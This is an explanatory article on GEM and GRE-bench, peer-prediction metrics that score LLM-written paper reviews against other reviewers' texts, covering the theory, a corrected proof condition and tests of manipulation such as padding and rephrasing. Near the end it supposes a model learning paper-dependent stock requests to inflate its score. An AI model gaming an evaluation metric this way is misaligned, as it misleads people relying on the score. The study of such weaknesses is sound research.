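# GEM and GRE-bench: scoring LLM-written judgments without a gold-standard reference

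## Scoring a judgment that has no correct answer

GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information) is a method for scoring written judgments, such as reviews of research papers, when there is no correct answer to compare them with. A review scores higher the more it helps a language model predict what another reviewer wrote about the same paper. GRE-bench (Generating Review Evaluation Benchmark) uses GEM to score reviews written by language models and ranks the models by the results. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduced both. The underlying idea predates language models and comes from peer prediction, a family of payment rules that economists and computer scientists devised to get honest opinions from people when nobody can check those opinions.

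Two reviews of the same paper show the difficulty. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) prints extracts from both, one written by a person and the other generated by OpenAI's GPT-4. The reviewed paper, about neural networks that learn symmetric functions, was submitted in 2020 to ICLR, a large machine learning conference that publishes its reviews. The human reviewer leans towards rejection, arguing that the field already knows how to learn such functions (a textbook exercise covers it) and that the ideas may not carry over to problems where prior knowledge is less precise. GPT-4's review calls the theoretical contribution valuable, praises the experiments but asks for more, and lists the restriction to a single hidden layer as both a strength and a weakness.

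Many readers will prefer the first review, which makes a definite claim that the paper's authors could try to answer. Most of the second review would fit any theory paper if the nouns were changed. But an equally competent reviewer could find the result significant, or raise an objection that appears in neither review, so the first review can't be treated as the correct answer.

Most automatic scoring of text needs a gold standard, meaning a reference answer that people accept as correct. BLEU and ROUGE, built for translation and summarization, count the words and phrases a text shares with its reference. BERTScore compares a language model's numerical representations of the words in the two texts, so synonyms also count. If the human review above were the reference, the GPT-4 review would gain credit for mentioning symmetric functions and initialization, while a sharp review that raised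 a different objection could score badly.

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) instructed to grade a response directly, without a reference. Xu and colleagues, for instance, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade reviews on understanding, coverage, substantiation and constructiveness. Style and length, as well as content, can affect these grades. Adding the same sentences to every review raised GPT-4o's scores. Human graders are another option, but Lu and colleagues point out that someone must then motivate them.

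### Peer prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed comparing each rater with another rater in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005), the paper that gave peer prediction its name. Simply rewarding agreement fails whenever one opinion is much more common than the other. A buyer who has a bad experience with a well-regarded eBay seller will still expect the next buyer to be satisfied, and so maximizes their expected reward by reporting satisfaction too.

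The alternative is to reward a report for how well it helps predict another reviewer's report. Suppose a conference asks two reviewers whether a paper is good or bad, and the organizer knows how likely each answer is. Each reviewer has a 0.5 chance of finding the paper good. If the first reviewer finds it good, the second has a 0.8 chance of finding it good too; if the first finds it bad, that chance is 0.2. When the first reviewer reports "good", the organizer forecasts "good" from the second with probability 0.8. The organizer then scores the first report by taking the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the second reviewer's actual report, and subtracting the logarithm of 0.5, which is the score the forecast would have earned without the first report. A score of zero means the first report did not improve the forecast.

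A report that matches the peer's earns ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or 0.47. A mismatch earns ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or −0.92. An honest reviewer matches an honest peer 80% of the time and so averages 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, about 0.19. These scores are in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

| Reviewer's strategy | Average after a good signal | Average after a bad signal | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
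| Report honestly | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Always report "good" | 0.19 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Always report the opposite | −0.64 | −0.64 | −0.64 |

The logarithmic score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means the expected score is highest when the forecast equals the forecaster's true belief. Only an honest report leads the organizer to that forecast, so honesty gives the reviewer the highest expected score. The subtraction doesn't change this, because the amount subtracted does not depend on the reviewer's report.

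The rule also works when most opinions lean the same way. In Miller and colleagues' example, 65% of experiences are good, and a rater who has had a bad one still gives the next rater a 54% chance of a good one. If raters were rewarded for agreeing, this rater would report "good". Under the logarithmic score (with nothing subtracted), an honest report scores higher on average (−0.69) than the false one (−0.75). Miller and colleagues prove that, in general, honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no rater gains by changing strategy alone.

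Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change that result, so the scores can be converted into payments large enough to compensate reviewers for their effort. In the example above, a reviewer who guesses without reading the paper scores −0.22 on average, about 0.4 nats less than an honest reviewer who reads it. If the reviewer values the effort of reading at $10, a rate of $25 per nat makes reading worthwhile.

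Honest reporting need not be the only equilibrium, though. If both reviewers always report "good", their reports always match and each reviewer earns 0.47 each time, more than twice the reward for honesty, and neither gains by deviating. Miller and colleagues list collusion among the limits of their method. Their suggested defences include choosing the comparison rater at random after the reports are in, and looking for suspicious patterns in the ratings.

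### What the 0.19 measures

The average reward for honesty has a meaning of its own. It equals the mutual information between the two reviewers' signals: how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. For random variables X and Y the definition is

I(X;Y) = Σ P(x,y) log ( P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y)) ),

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. In the example, both reviewers find the paper good with probability 0.4, both find it bad with probability 0.4, and each of the two kinds of disagreement has probability 0.1. Unrelated signals would give every combination 0.25. The sum is therefore 0.8 ln(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.1/0.25), which is 0.19 again. Full knowledge of the peer's signal would be worth ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so one reviewer's opinion supplies a little over a quarter of it.

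The same quantity for a single pair is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x;y) = log P(y|x) − log P(y).

The PMI is 0.47 for a pair of matching signals and −0.92 for a pair that differ. One pair is weak evidence of how informative a reviewer is, but the average PMI over many pairs approaches the mutual information. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, prove more generally that the expected gain in logarithmic score from knowing X when predicting Y equals the mutual information I(X;Y).

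That equality holds only when the forecasts are right. If a reviewer always reports "good", the mutual information between the two reports is zero, but the score is −0.22 because the organizer still treats the report as informative. The gap is larger for a reviewer who always lies. Anyone who knows to reverse the lies can recover the full 0.19 nats, but the organizer doesn't know this, so the score is −0.64. The score is the information in the report minus a penalty for misinterpreting it, and this penalty matters again when an imperfect language model makes the forecasts.

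### The missing probabilities

The scoring rule requires the organizer to know the joint distribution of reports, that is, how often a peer says "good" when this reviewer says "bad", and so on. A site with a long history of star ratings can estimate this distribution. Estimating it for written opinions is much harder, because two reviewers almost never produce the same text. Miller and colleagues noted that a full account of a restaurant visit might take pages, and considered it often impractical to elicit one.

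When answers are simple, two methods work without advance knowledge. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004), developed independently of Miller and colleagues' work at about the same time, asks each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Multi-task mechanisms, which began with Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh in 2013, give people many similar questions and use the answers to estimate how much more two people agree than they would by chance.

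Kong and Schoenebeck (2019) showed that these schemes and the original peer prediction rule all, in effect, pay people for some form of mutual information between their reports. This rewards honesty because of the data processing inequality: an operation on X that adds no new information about Y cannot increase the mutual information between them. Lying, guessing and leaving things out are all operations of this kind on what a person knows. Paying for mutual information also removes the reward for the "everyone says good" equilibrium, since constant reports share no information.

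Under Kong and Schoenebeck's general rule, a reviewer who consistently swaps "good" and "bad" loses no information and so earns as much as an honest one. They prove that no truthful mechanism without prior knowledge can make honesty strictly better than such relabelling. They also describe the rule as partly "wishful thinking", because computing the payment requires the joint distribution of the reviewers' answers. An organizer can estimate this by counting answers to many similar multiple-choice questions, but counting doesn't work for free text.

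### Language models as the source of probabilities

Lu and colleagues took the missing distribution from a language model, which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of a review's tokens gives the probability of the whole review, and putting another review in the prompt makes that probability conditional on the other review. The model's probabilities also reflect the ordinary meanings of words, so a review that reversed all its verdicts should score lower, as the liar does in the table.

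The Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism (GPPM) scores a reviewer's report x by log P(y|x), the log probability that a language model assigns to a peer's review y of the same item, given x. The Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism (GSPPM) adds a synopsis θ to the prompt, such as the paper's abstract, and scores log P(y|x,θ). A review that only restates the abstract can raise its score under GPPM, because the abstract contains much of the vocabulary that the peer will use. Under GSPPM, the model already has the abstract, so restating it adds almost nothing to the score.

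The theorem covers reviewers who choose between high effort, low effort and no effort. It assumes that the language model's conditional distribution over peer reviews is within ε of the true one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. If the peer makes a high effort and reports truthfully, a reviewer who does the same outscores one who makes no effort by at least I(X;Y) − ε on average, where I(X;Y) is the mutual information between the two reviews. The average margin over a low-effort reviewer is at least the information that the extra effort adds, minus ε. Once payments are large enough to cover the cost of effort, high effort and truthful reporting form an approximate equilibrium, in which no reviewer can gain more than αε by deviating, where α is the payment per nat. If the model is perfect, ε is zero and the equilibrium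 is exact.

Lu and colleagues rightly call the assumption strong. Nobody has the true distribution of reviews to compare a model with, so ε is unknown for any real model. The theorem shows why the method should work if the model is good enough, but whether a model is good enough has to be tested by experiment.

For the experiments they drew on 911 reviews of 300 papers from ICLR 2020, a year in which they could assume that people had written all of them. GPT-4 first rewrote each review in a standard format, to remove differences of style, and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, supplied the probabilities. In 500 trials they scored a human review against another human review of the same paper, then put a machine-written review in its place and scored again. The average fell every time:

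| Mechanism | Drop with a GPT-4 review | Drop with a GPT-3.5 review |
|---|---|---|
| GPPM | 2.9 (standard deviation 20.5) | 10.0 (19.3) |
| GSPPM | 5.4 (14.7) | 9.2 (14.2) |

Human reviews scored highest under both mechanisms, followed by GPT-4's and then GPT-3.5's. Using the synopsis made the gap between GPT-4's reviews and the human ones easier to distinguish from noise, as the theory had suggested. Lu and colleagues had assumed this order of quality beforehand, so the experiment tests whether the score reproduces an expected ranking. It gives no independent evidence that the human reviews were better, and the models tested date from 2023.

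The differences are roughly normally distributed, and their standard deviations imply that the GPT-4 review would outscore the human one in about 44% of trials under GPPM and 36% under GSPPM. That makes the scores a poor basis for paying a reviewer for a single review. Short, casual text is even harder to score. When Lu and colleagues deleted every other sentence from Yelp customer reviews, the drop in GPPM's score was barely statistically significant (p ≈ 0.02). In a second version, where GPT-4 estimated the probabilities by rating how well individual statements fitted, the drop was not significant at the usual threshold (p ≈ 0.07).

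This noise matters much less when comparing language models, because each model can review hundreds of papers and the errors largely average out. Xu and colleagues, including four of the five people behind GPPM, adapted the method for this purpose. The original score, log P(y|x), is enough to motivate a reviewer, but it is awkward as a measurement because a long or unusual peer review has a low probability whatever the candidate wrote. GEM therefore subtracts log P(y), which turns the score into an estimate of PMI and its average into an estimate of mutual information. The subtraction doesn't change the order of two models scored against the same peer reviews, but it makes scores on different papers easier to compare, and a score of zero now means that the candidate's review does not change the estimated probability of the peer review.

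The strategic problem also changes. The peer reviews are written before the model's, so the model and the peer reviewers cannot agree to both answer "good". The remaining risk is that a model or its developer could raise the score by changing a review's wording or length.

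## How GEM computes a score and what its theorem guarantees

Xu and colleagues preprocess the reviews to limit the effects of wording and length before computing any probabilities. A language model, GPT-4o by default, rewrites the candidate's review and the peer reference as lists of short lines. Each line holds one evaluation and begins "The reviewer appreciates", "The reviewer criticizes", "The reviewer questions" or "The reviewer suggests". The model must split a sentence that praises both the writing and the experiments into two lines. It must also leave out the paper's topics, ideas, methods, findings and mathematical symbols. Otherwise, shared technical terms alone would make any two reviews of the same paper help predict each other.

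The human review of the paper on symmetric functions, for instance, might become two lines: "The reviewer criticizes the limited significance of the results" and "The reviewer questions whether the ideas apply to harder problems". The textbook exercise that supports the first objection would probably disappear. A reviewer who gave a poor reason for the same objection, or no reason at all, could get the same line and the same score. GEM therefore mainly measures which judgments a review makes, and it only weakly measures how well the reviewer argues for them.

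### Predicting the peer's lines

The evaluation model (Llama 3.1, in its 8B or 70B version) then receives a prompt that gives it the role of a second reviewer. The prompt has a slot for the paper's abstract, which plain GEM leaves unused, and a slot for the first reviewer's judgments. The model doesn't write anything of its own. The program feeds it the peer's lines one token at a time and records the probability that the model gave each token before seeing it. Adding up the logarithms gives the log probability of the whole list:

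log P(y|x) = Σ log P(yₖ | y₁ … yₖ₋₁, x),

where x is the candidate's list of lines, y is the peer's, and yₖ is the k-th token of y.

The program does this twice, once with the candidate's lines in the prompt and once with the words "Not Available" in their place. It then subtracts the second result, log P(y), from the first to get the estimated PMI, which is the GEM score. If a paper has several peer reviews, the candidate's score for that paper is the average over them, and the benchmark score is the average over all papers.

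Many tokens hardly affect the score. For example, every line starts with "The reviewer", so the model predicts those words almost perfectly in both runs and they cancel out. The score comes mostly from tokens where the peer could have written several things, such as whether the next line is praise or criticism, and of what. If the candidate's review raises the probability of the word "baselines" from 0.02 to 0.2, that token adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The model also conditions on the peer's earlier lines, so a judgment that those lines already make likely adds little to the candidate's score. The score is a sum over tokens, so papers with long peer reviews tend to weigh more in the benchmark than papers with short ones.

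### Four versions of the score

Xu and colleagues define four versions, each of which withholds credit for more than the one before:

| Version | Reviews | Synopsis in both runs | What should stop earning credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEM-raw | Original text | None | Nothing |
| GEM | Preprocessed | None | Shared style and technical vocabulary |
| GEM-S (abstract) | Preprocessed | Abstract | Judgments that the abstract makes predictable |
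| GEM-S (ASSW) | Preprocessed | Abstract and author-stated strengths and weaknesses | Points that the authors make about their own paper |

GEM-S applies the idea behind GSPPM to the new score. The synopsis θ is in the prompt in both runs:

GEM-S(θ, x, y) = log P(y|x, θ) − log P(y|θ).

For the ASSW version, GPT-4o reads the full paper and lists the strengths and weaknesses that the authors claim for their own work, without adding opinions. A language model can fill much of a review by repeating the paper's stated contributions and limitations. Some peers will mention the same points, so GEM rewards the repetition, and GEM-S (abstract) still rewards repeated points that the abstract leaves out. With the authors' claims in the prompt, repeating them should add little to the score, which depends more on criticism that the reviewer worked out independently.

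How much each synopsis removes from the score depends on the evaluation model. A capable model can infer from an abstract which judgments reviewers are likely to make, but a weaker one may miss the connection until the candidate's review states those judgments in the same format as the peer review. The candidate then still gets credit for restating the abstract.

The following invented log probabilities show how the versions can differ. The specific review points out a missing comparison that the peer also noticed. The generic one praises the clear writing and suggests more experiments.

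| Judgments in the prompt | Peer's log probability without the abstract | With the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| None | −75 | −66 |
| Specific review | −60 | −58 |
| Generic review | −70 | −65 |

GEM is −60 − (−75) = 15 for the specific review and 5 for the generic one. GEM-S is 8 for the specific review and 1 for the generic one. The abstract alone raises the log probability of the peer's text by 9, which lowers the generic review's score by four-fifths and the specific review's by about half. A GEM of 15 means that the specific review makes the peer's text about 3.3 million times more likely. For a peer review of 100 tokens, this is an average increase in probability of about 16% per token.

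The specific review leads by 10 whether or not log P(y) is subtracted. Adding a synopsis can change a ranking because it changes log P(y|x) by a different amount for each candidate.

### Blackwell order

To prove that better candidates get higher scores, Xu and colleagues need a definition of "better" that doesn't depend on a correct answer. They use one that the statistician David Blackwell introduced in the early 1950s. It treats a candidate as a source that produces each possible review of a given paper with some probability. Candidate H dominates candidate L in the Blackwell order if someone could imitate L by altering H's reviews, possibly at random, without looking at the paper. Such an alteration is called a "garbling", and deleting every other sentence is one example.

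Blackwell proved that this definition is equivalent to a more practical one. As *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) explains, one source dominates another exactly when it lets a person do at least as well in every decision problem. If H dominates L, an editor would never do better with L's reviews than with H's, whether deciding to accept the paper, give it a prize or ask for revisions.

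The order is partial and leaves many pairs of candidates unranked. If one reviewer checks the proofs and another checks the experiments, neither review is a garbled version of the other, and which is more useful depends on the decision.

### The data processing inequality

Garbling a review cannot add information about the peer's review. In the peer prediction example, the two reviewers' verdicts match 80% of the time and share 0.19 nats of information. Reversing the first reviewer's verdict at random a quarter of the time lowers the probability of a match to 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65 and the shared information to 0.05 nats.

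The general proof is short. Let X_H be H's review, X_L a garbled copy of it and Y the peer's review. The information that X_H and X_L together give about Y splits up in two ways:

I(X_H;Y) + I(X_L;Y|X_H) = I(X_L;Y) + I(X_H;Y|X_L).

The second term on the left is zero, because someone who already has H's review learns nothing more about the peer from a garbled copy of it. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X_H;Y) ≥ I(X_L;Y). This is the data processing inequality.

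To apply this to two separate candidates, Xu and colleagues assume that the candidate's and the peer's reviews are independent given the paper. The reviews may resemble each other because both describe the same paper, but not because one writer saw the other's review. A language model that memorized the peer reviews during training would violate this assumption.

The inequality works in only one direction. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) point out in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* that one source can carry less information than another for every input distribution without being a garbled version of it. So even if mutual information were measured perfectly, a higher value would not show that one candidate's reviews are better for every purpose.

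### Proposition 3.1 and its proof

P is the true distribution of peer reviews, and Q is the evaluation model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log (P(y)/Q(y)). The proposition, with one correction explained in the next subsection, is as follows.

Suppose H dominates L in the Blackwell order, and D(P(Y|x) ‖ Q(Y|x)) < ε for every review x that H might write. Then, as the number of papers goes to infinity, H's average GEM score is at least L's minus ε.

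1. Both candidates face the same peer reviews, so the average of log Q(y) is the same for both and cancels. With enough papers, the averages also settle at their expected values. It is therefore enough to compare the expected value of log Q(Y|X_H) with that of log Q(Y|X_L).

2. If the evaluation model's probabilities were exact, H's expected value would be −H(Y|X_H), where H(Y|X_H) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about the peer's review that remains after reading H's. Errors lower this value by the average KL divergence, which is less than ε. H's expected value is therefore at least −H(Y|X_H) − ε. Since I(X_H;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X_H), this equals I(X_H;Y) − H(Y) − ε.

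3. The logarithmic score is proper, so no forecast based on L's reviews can beat the true probabilities on average. L's expected value is at most −H(Y|X_L), which equals I(X_L;Y) − H(Y).

4. Subtracting, H's lead over L is at least I(X_H;Y) − I(X_L;Y) − ε. By the data processing inequality the difference between the first two terms is not negative, so the lead is at least −ε.

Step 4 shows slightly more than the proposition states. H is certain to score higher than L if its real advantage in information is larger than ε. The evaluation model needs to be accurate only for H's reviews, because mistakes on L's reviews can only lower L's score. The proof uses the Blackwell order only to establish that H has at least as much information as L, so the conclusion holds for any pair of candidates that meets this condition.

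The proof requires the peer's reviews to depend on the paper but not to be correct, so GEM can work without a gold standard. Careless peers write reviews that share little information with anyone else's, so the scores of good and bad candidates get closer together while ε stays the same.

### The direction of the KL condition

Xu and colleagues state the condition in reverse, as D(Q‖P), in both Proposition 3.1 and the corresponding result for GEM-S. That version is too weak. Step 2 averages over the reviews that peers actually write, so the condition must penalize the evaluation model for giving low probability to a review that occurs. D(P‖Q) does this, but D(Q‖P) averages over the model's predicted distribution, so reviews that the model wrongly rules out have almost no effect on it.

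As an extreme example, suppose that after a certain review by H, one unusual peer review has a true probability of 0.01, but the evaluation model gives it a probability of e^−500 and gets the relative probabilities of all the others right. D(Q‖P) is then 0.01 nats, while D(P‖Q) is about 4.9 nats. The expected score for H's review falls by about 4.9, so H could score well below a garbled version of itself even though the printed condition holds with a tiny ε.

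The printed condition seems to have its two distributions reversed by mistake, and the proposition holds once they are swapped. Lu and colleagues state the condition as D(P‖Q) in the assumption behind GPPM, and the proof for GEM follows theirs.

### How accurate the probabilities have to be

The bound ε applies to the whole peer review, and errors add up over its tokens. An average divergence of 0.05 nats per token comes to 5 nats over 100 tokens, as much as the generic review's GEM score in the example above.

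The absolute score is harder to interpret than the ranking. By the same algebra as in step 2, the average GEM score approaches

I(X;Y) − (average KL divergence given the candidate's review) + (KL divergence without it).

The last term raises the score. If the evaluation model is bad at predicting what reviewers say when it has no example to work from, almost any review will help it, and every candidate's score goes up. This may be why GRE-bench scores are more than twice as high with the 8B evaluation model as with the 70B one. Scores that different can't both be good estimates of the same mutual information. The extra term cancels when candidates are scored against the same peer reviews, so it doesn't affect their rankings.

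One of the paper's checks is whether the evaluation model's estimates are symmetric, meaning that P(x)P(y|x) equals P(y)P(x|y), as it does for true probabilities. Xu and colleagues computed both products for 5,328 pairs of reviews from 500 papers and found a rank correlation of 0.943. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because both products contain the probabilities of the two reviews taken separately. Those probabilities vary greatly with length, which alone would produce a high correlation even if the PMI estimates in the two directions disagreed.

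They also tried to improve the probabilities by fine-tuning the 8B model on reviews of 1,000 other papers. When half the sentences of a review were missing, the fine-tuned model's scores fell less, relative to their spread, than the original model's. Fine-tuning for the prediction task evidently doesn't guarantee a more sensitive metric.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the same difference of log probabilities to score language models' answers against one another. Their first guarantee assumes that all the answering and predicting models share one joint distribution of answers, an assumption they call unrealistic. Their second guarantee instead assumes a large pool of answering and predicting models whose beliefs come from the same population. GEM uses a single evaluation model, so it has no pool over which individual errors could average out.

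Other measures of shared information also obey the data processing inequality. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) places GEM in a family of such metrics, where GEM is the one that uses KL divergence and estimates it directly from the probabilities. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, prefer total variation distance, which has an upper limit. They prove that a method that only counts how often reports coincide, and assumes nothing about their distribution, can't reliably certify more than ln(2kN²) nats of mutual information from N pairs, where 1/k is part of the allowed failure rate. For 300 papers and k = 20, the limit is about 15 nats, and nearly all the GEM scores in GRE-bench are higher. The limit doesn't apply to GEM, which isn't a counting method, but the comparison shows how much GEM's scores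 depend on the language model's knowledge of which judgments go together.

### What the guarantee does not cover

The proposition compares reviews after preprocessing. Suppose a reviewer makes a good point so obscurely that GPT-4o leaves it out of the list. A clearer rewording adds no information to the review, but it adds a line to the list, and the score can rise. The data processing inequality doesn't rule this out, because the clearer list is not a garbled version of the first one. How well GEM resists rewording therefore depends on the preprocessing model, and some manipulations do raise the score when that model is weaker than GPT-4o. Robertson and Koyejo similarly argue that separating preprocessing from scoring confounds the formal analysis of manipulation.

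A candidate can also go back to the paper for points that peers are likely to make. Adding the same stock sentence to every review is a form of garbling and would not raise the score if the probabilities were accurate. But a model might learn to request larger datasets for empirical papers and experiments for theoretical ones. These additions depend on the paper, so they carry information about what peers will write, and they raise the score whether or not the paper's authors learn anything useful. Robertson and Koyejo exclude this kind of strategy from their own guarantee for the same reason, and they did not test it.

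The proposition as stated doesn't apply to most of the comparisons that GRE-bench makes. Lu and colleagues note that a machine-written review is not a distorted report of a human reviewer's opinion, because the machine has read the paper itself. The same is true of any two language models in the benchmark, so neither model's reviews are likely to be a distorted version of the other's. If the probabilities are good enough, the proof still supports ranking models by the information they share with peers, but it doesn't show that the higher-ranked model writes better reviews.

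Robertson and Koyejo say that such a score measures information shared with peers, not correctness. If a candidate is the only reviewer to find a fatal error in a proof, the point may earn nothing. It may even lower the score if the peer praised the theory, because it makes that praise less likely. If the candidate and the peer both overlook an experiment in the appendix and complain that it is missing, the candidate's score rises. Over many papers, a candidate who finds real flaws will do well to the extent that other reviewers find them too. Xu and colleagues also warn that GEM might unfairly rank GPT-4o first if all the peer reviews came from GPT-4o.

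## GEM and an LLM judge compared on accuracy and manipulation

The proof doesn't show whether GEM's scores agree with a careful reader's opinion of a review, or whether changing the review's style or length can raise them. Xu and colleagues tested both, mainly against an LLM judge called LMExaminer. The judge, GPT-4o, reads the full paper and the review and scores the review from 0 to 10. GEM's evaluation model, Llama 3.1 8B in these tests, never sees the full paper.

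### Agreement with an instructor's grades

The human grades came from a graduate machine learning class with 30 project proposals and about 180 student reviews of them. An instructor graded each review A, B or C for the quality of its written feedback. Xu and colleagues scored each review with GEM by using the other reviews of the same proposal as peer references and averaging the results. GPT-4o wrote a short abstract of each proposal for GEM-S.

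They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between each metric's scores and the instructor's grades. The correlation is 1 when the metric ranks the reviews in the same order as the instructor and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.

| Metric | Correlation with grades |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o judge | 0.537 |
| GEM-S | 0.479 |
| GEM | 0.431 |
| GEM-raw | 0.300 |
| BARTScore-recall | 0.164 |
| BLEU | 0.023 |
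| BERTScore | −0.061 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.244 |
| BARTScore-precision | −0.511 |

Of the methods compared, the LLM judge agrees most closely with the instructor, but its lead over GEM-S could be due to chance. With this many reviews, the 95% intervals overlap: roughly 0.42 to 0.64 for the judge and 0.35 to 0.59 for GEM-S.

The table also suggests what each part of GEM contributes. BARTScore-recall measures how probable the peer's review is given the candidate's, so it is roughly GEM-raw without the subtraction of log P(y). That subtraction matters here because the test compares reviews of different proposals. Preprocessing raises the correlation from 0.300 to 0.431, and the synopsis raises it to 0.479.

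The correlation of −0.511 for BARTScore-precision suggests a weakness in the test. This metric measures how probable the candidate's review is given the peer's, and longer texts usually have lower probabilities. On ICLR reviews, the score rose when Xu and colleagues deleted half the sentences and fell when they added padding. If the score mainly tracks length in the student reviews too, then the instructor tended to give longer reviews better grades, and a word count might predict those grades about as well as the judge does. Longer reviews often contain more useful feedback, but these correlations can't show how much of the judge's or GEM's success comes from content rather than length.

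### Removing information

For the other tests, Xu and colleagues took 300 papers from ICLR 2023 and three human reviews of each, using one as the candidate and two as peer references. They changed the candidate review, scored it again and divided the change in the mean score by the pooled standard deviation. This standardized mean difference can be compared across metrics with different scales.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
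|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.290 | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Delete them and fill the gaps with empty sentences | −0.417 | −0.308 | −0.206 |
| Substitute a review written from the abstract alone | +0.715 | −0.191 | −0.566 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.187 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.104 | −0.107 | −0.114 |
| Add padding | +0.105 | −0.063 | −0.070 |

A good metric should fall in the first three rows and not rise in the last three. Every number in the table is statistically significant.

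The LLM judge is much better than GEM at detecting deleted sentences. If scores are roughly normal, the deletions move an average review down to about the 10th percentile of the judge's scores, but only to the 34th percentile of GEM's. Part of the judge's drop probably comes from the text being broken and shorter, though. When GPT-4o filled the gaps with sentences it was told to keep uninformative, the judge's drop shrank by two-thirds and GEM's by a quarter. The judge's drop was still larger than that of GEM or GEM-S.

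The third row covers reviews that Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet wrote after reading only the abstract. The prompt required at least four reasons to accept the paper and four to reject it, each with detailed arguments and evidence, so the model had to guess much of the detail. The judge could check these reviews against the full paper but still scored them well above the human ones. GEM scored them a little lower than the human reviews, and GEM-S much lower, as it should.

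This is the strongest result against the judge, but it counts against the judge only if the human reviews were better. We can't use the Blackwell order to confirm that, because Claude's review is not a garbled version of the human one. Some human reviewers may have written two careless paragraphs that were worse than a thorough guess.

### Rephrasing and padding

Rephrasing and padding raised the judge's scores by 0.10 to 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average review to between the 54th and 57th percentile. Deleting sentences had a much larger effect. Rephrasing should not improve any of the four qualities listed in the judge's instructions, although the rephrasing prompt also told the model to improve the writing and correct the grammar, which many human graders would reward too.

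The padding consisted of a stock introduction to each section of the review, such as a statement that the section would discuss strengths and weaknesses, and a sentence naming two strengths and two weaknesses the review already mentioned. The padding added no new information, although it may have made the main points easier for the judge to find.

GEM and GEM-S fell slightly in all three manipulation tests. Xu and colleagues count this as a pass because they require only that the score not rise. A metric that fell after any change would pass all six tests, so the size of each change matters as well as its direction. Deleting sentences lowers GEM about seven times as much as GPT-4o rephrasing does, and the ratio is the same for the judge. When deletion is compared with Llama rephrasing and with padding, the ratios are about 4 and 6 for GEM and about 12 in both cases for the judge. Relative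 to sensitivity to lost information, these manipulations therefore affect the judge's score no more than they affect GEM.

GEM's errors are safer than the judge's because they don't give someone who wants a higher score a reason to pad a review. This matters most when a score becomes a target, as when Qiu and colleagues use a score of the same form to train models. In a one-off comparison of reviews that nobody has tried to inflate, the judge's small bias may be less of a problem than GEM's weaker response to missing content.

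Xu and colleagues repeated most of these tests on Yelp reviews of 300 restaurants, using each restaurant's categories as the synopsis. Rephrasing raised the judge's scores more than before, by 0.300 with GPT-4o and 0.453 with Llama 3.1, while GEM and GEM-S scores changed by at most about 0.02. The judge again detected deleted sentences best (−1.245, against −0.386 for GEM). But replacing each review with one of a different restaurant lowered GEM's score by 0.516 and the judge's by only 0.204. The reviews were all at least 1,000 characters long, so the result doesn't extend to the short comments common on such sites.

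### The effect of the preprocessing model

Xu and colleagues also reran the ICLR tests with Llama 3.2 90B doing the preprocessing in place of GPT-4o:

| Change to the review | GEM, GPT-4o preprocessing | GEM, Llama preprocessing | GEM-S, Llama preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.401 | −0.566 | −0.549 |
| Substitute an abstract-only review | −0.191 | −0.078 | −0.327 |
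| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.058 | −0.132 | −0.126 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.107 | +0.124 | +0.156 |
| Add padding | −0.063 | +0.138 | +0.112 |

With Llama preprocessing, padding raises GEM and GEM-S scores at least as much as the judge's scores, and GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades falls to 0.274. But GEM becomes more sensitive to deleted sentences, so someone who checked only for lost information would think switching to Llama had improved the metric.

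This is probably because the weaker model turns some of the padding into extra lines, which the evaluation model then treats as judgments. Xu and colleagues expect better preprocessing models to make GEM more accurate and robust. That is plausible, but they compared only two preprocessing models, and anyone who switches models would have to repeat the manipulation tests.

The LLM judge graded the original reviews, while GEM scored versions from which GPT-4o had removed most of the style and padding. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of preprocessing with the effect of the scoring rule. Giving the judge the same preprocessed reviews would separate the two. If the judge's scores were then no longer inflated, preprocessing alone would be enough to protect a judge against these manipulations, and the case for GEM would depend more on results like the abstract-only test.

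### Ten domains and a different information score

Robertson and Koyejo compared information-based scores with judges on a wider range of tasks: two translation datasets, seven summarization datasets and reviews of 100 ICLR 2023 papers. Each item had about 30 responses, nearly all written by GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, with different instructions for each. Good-faith responses were accurate or changed only the style, while problematic ones distorted the source or showed little effort. The effect size d is the number of standard deviations by which a metric scores good-faith responses above problematic ones. It uses paired comparisons, so its values are not comparable with the ones above.

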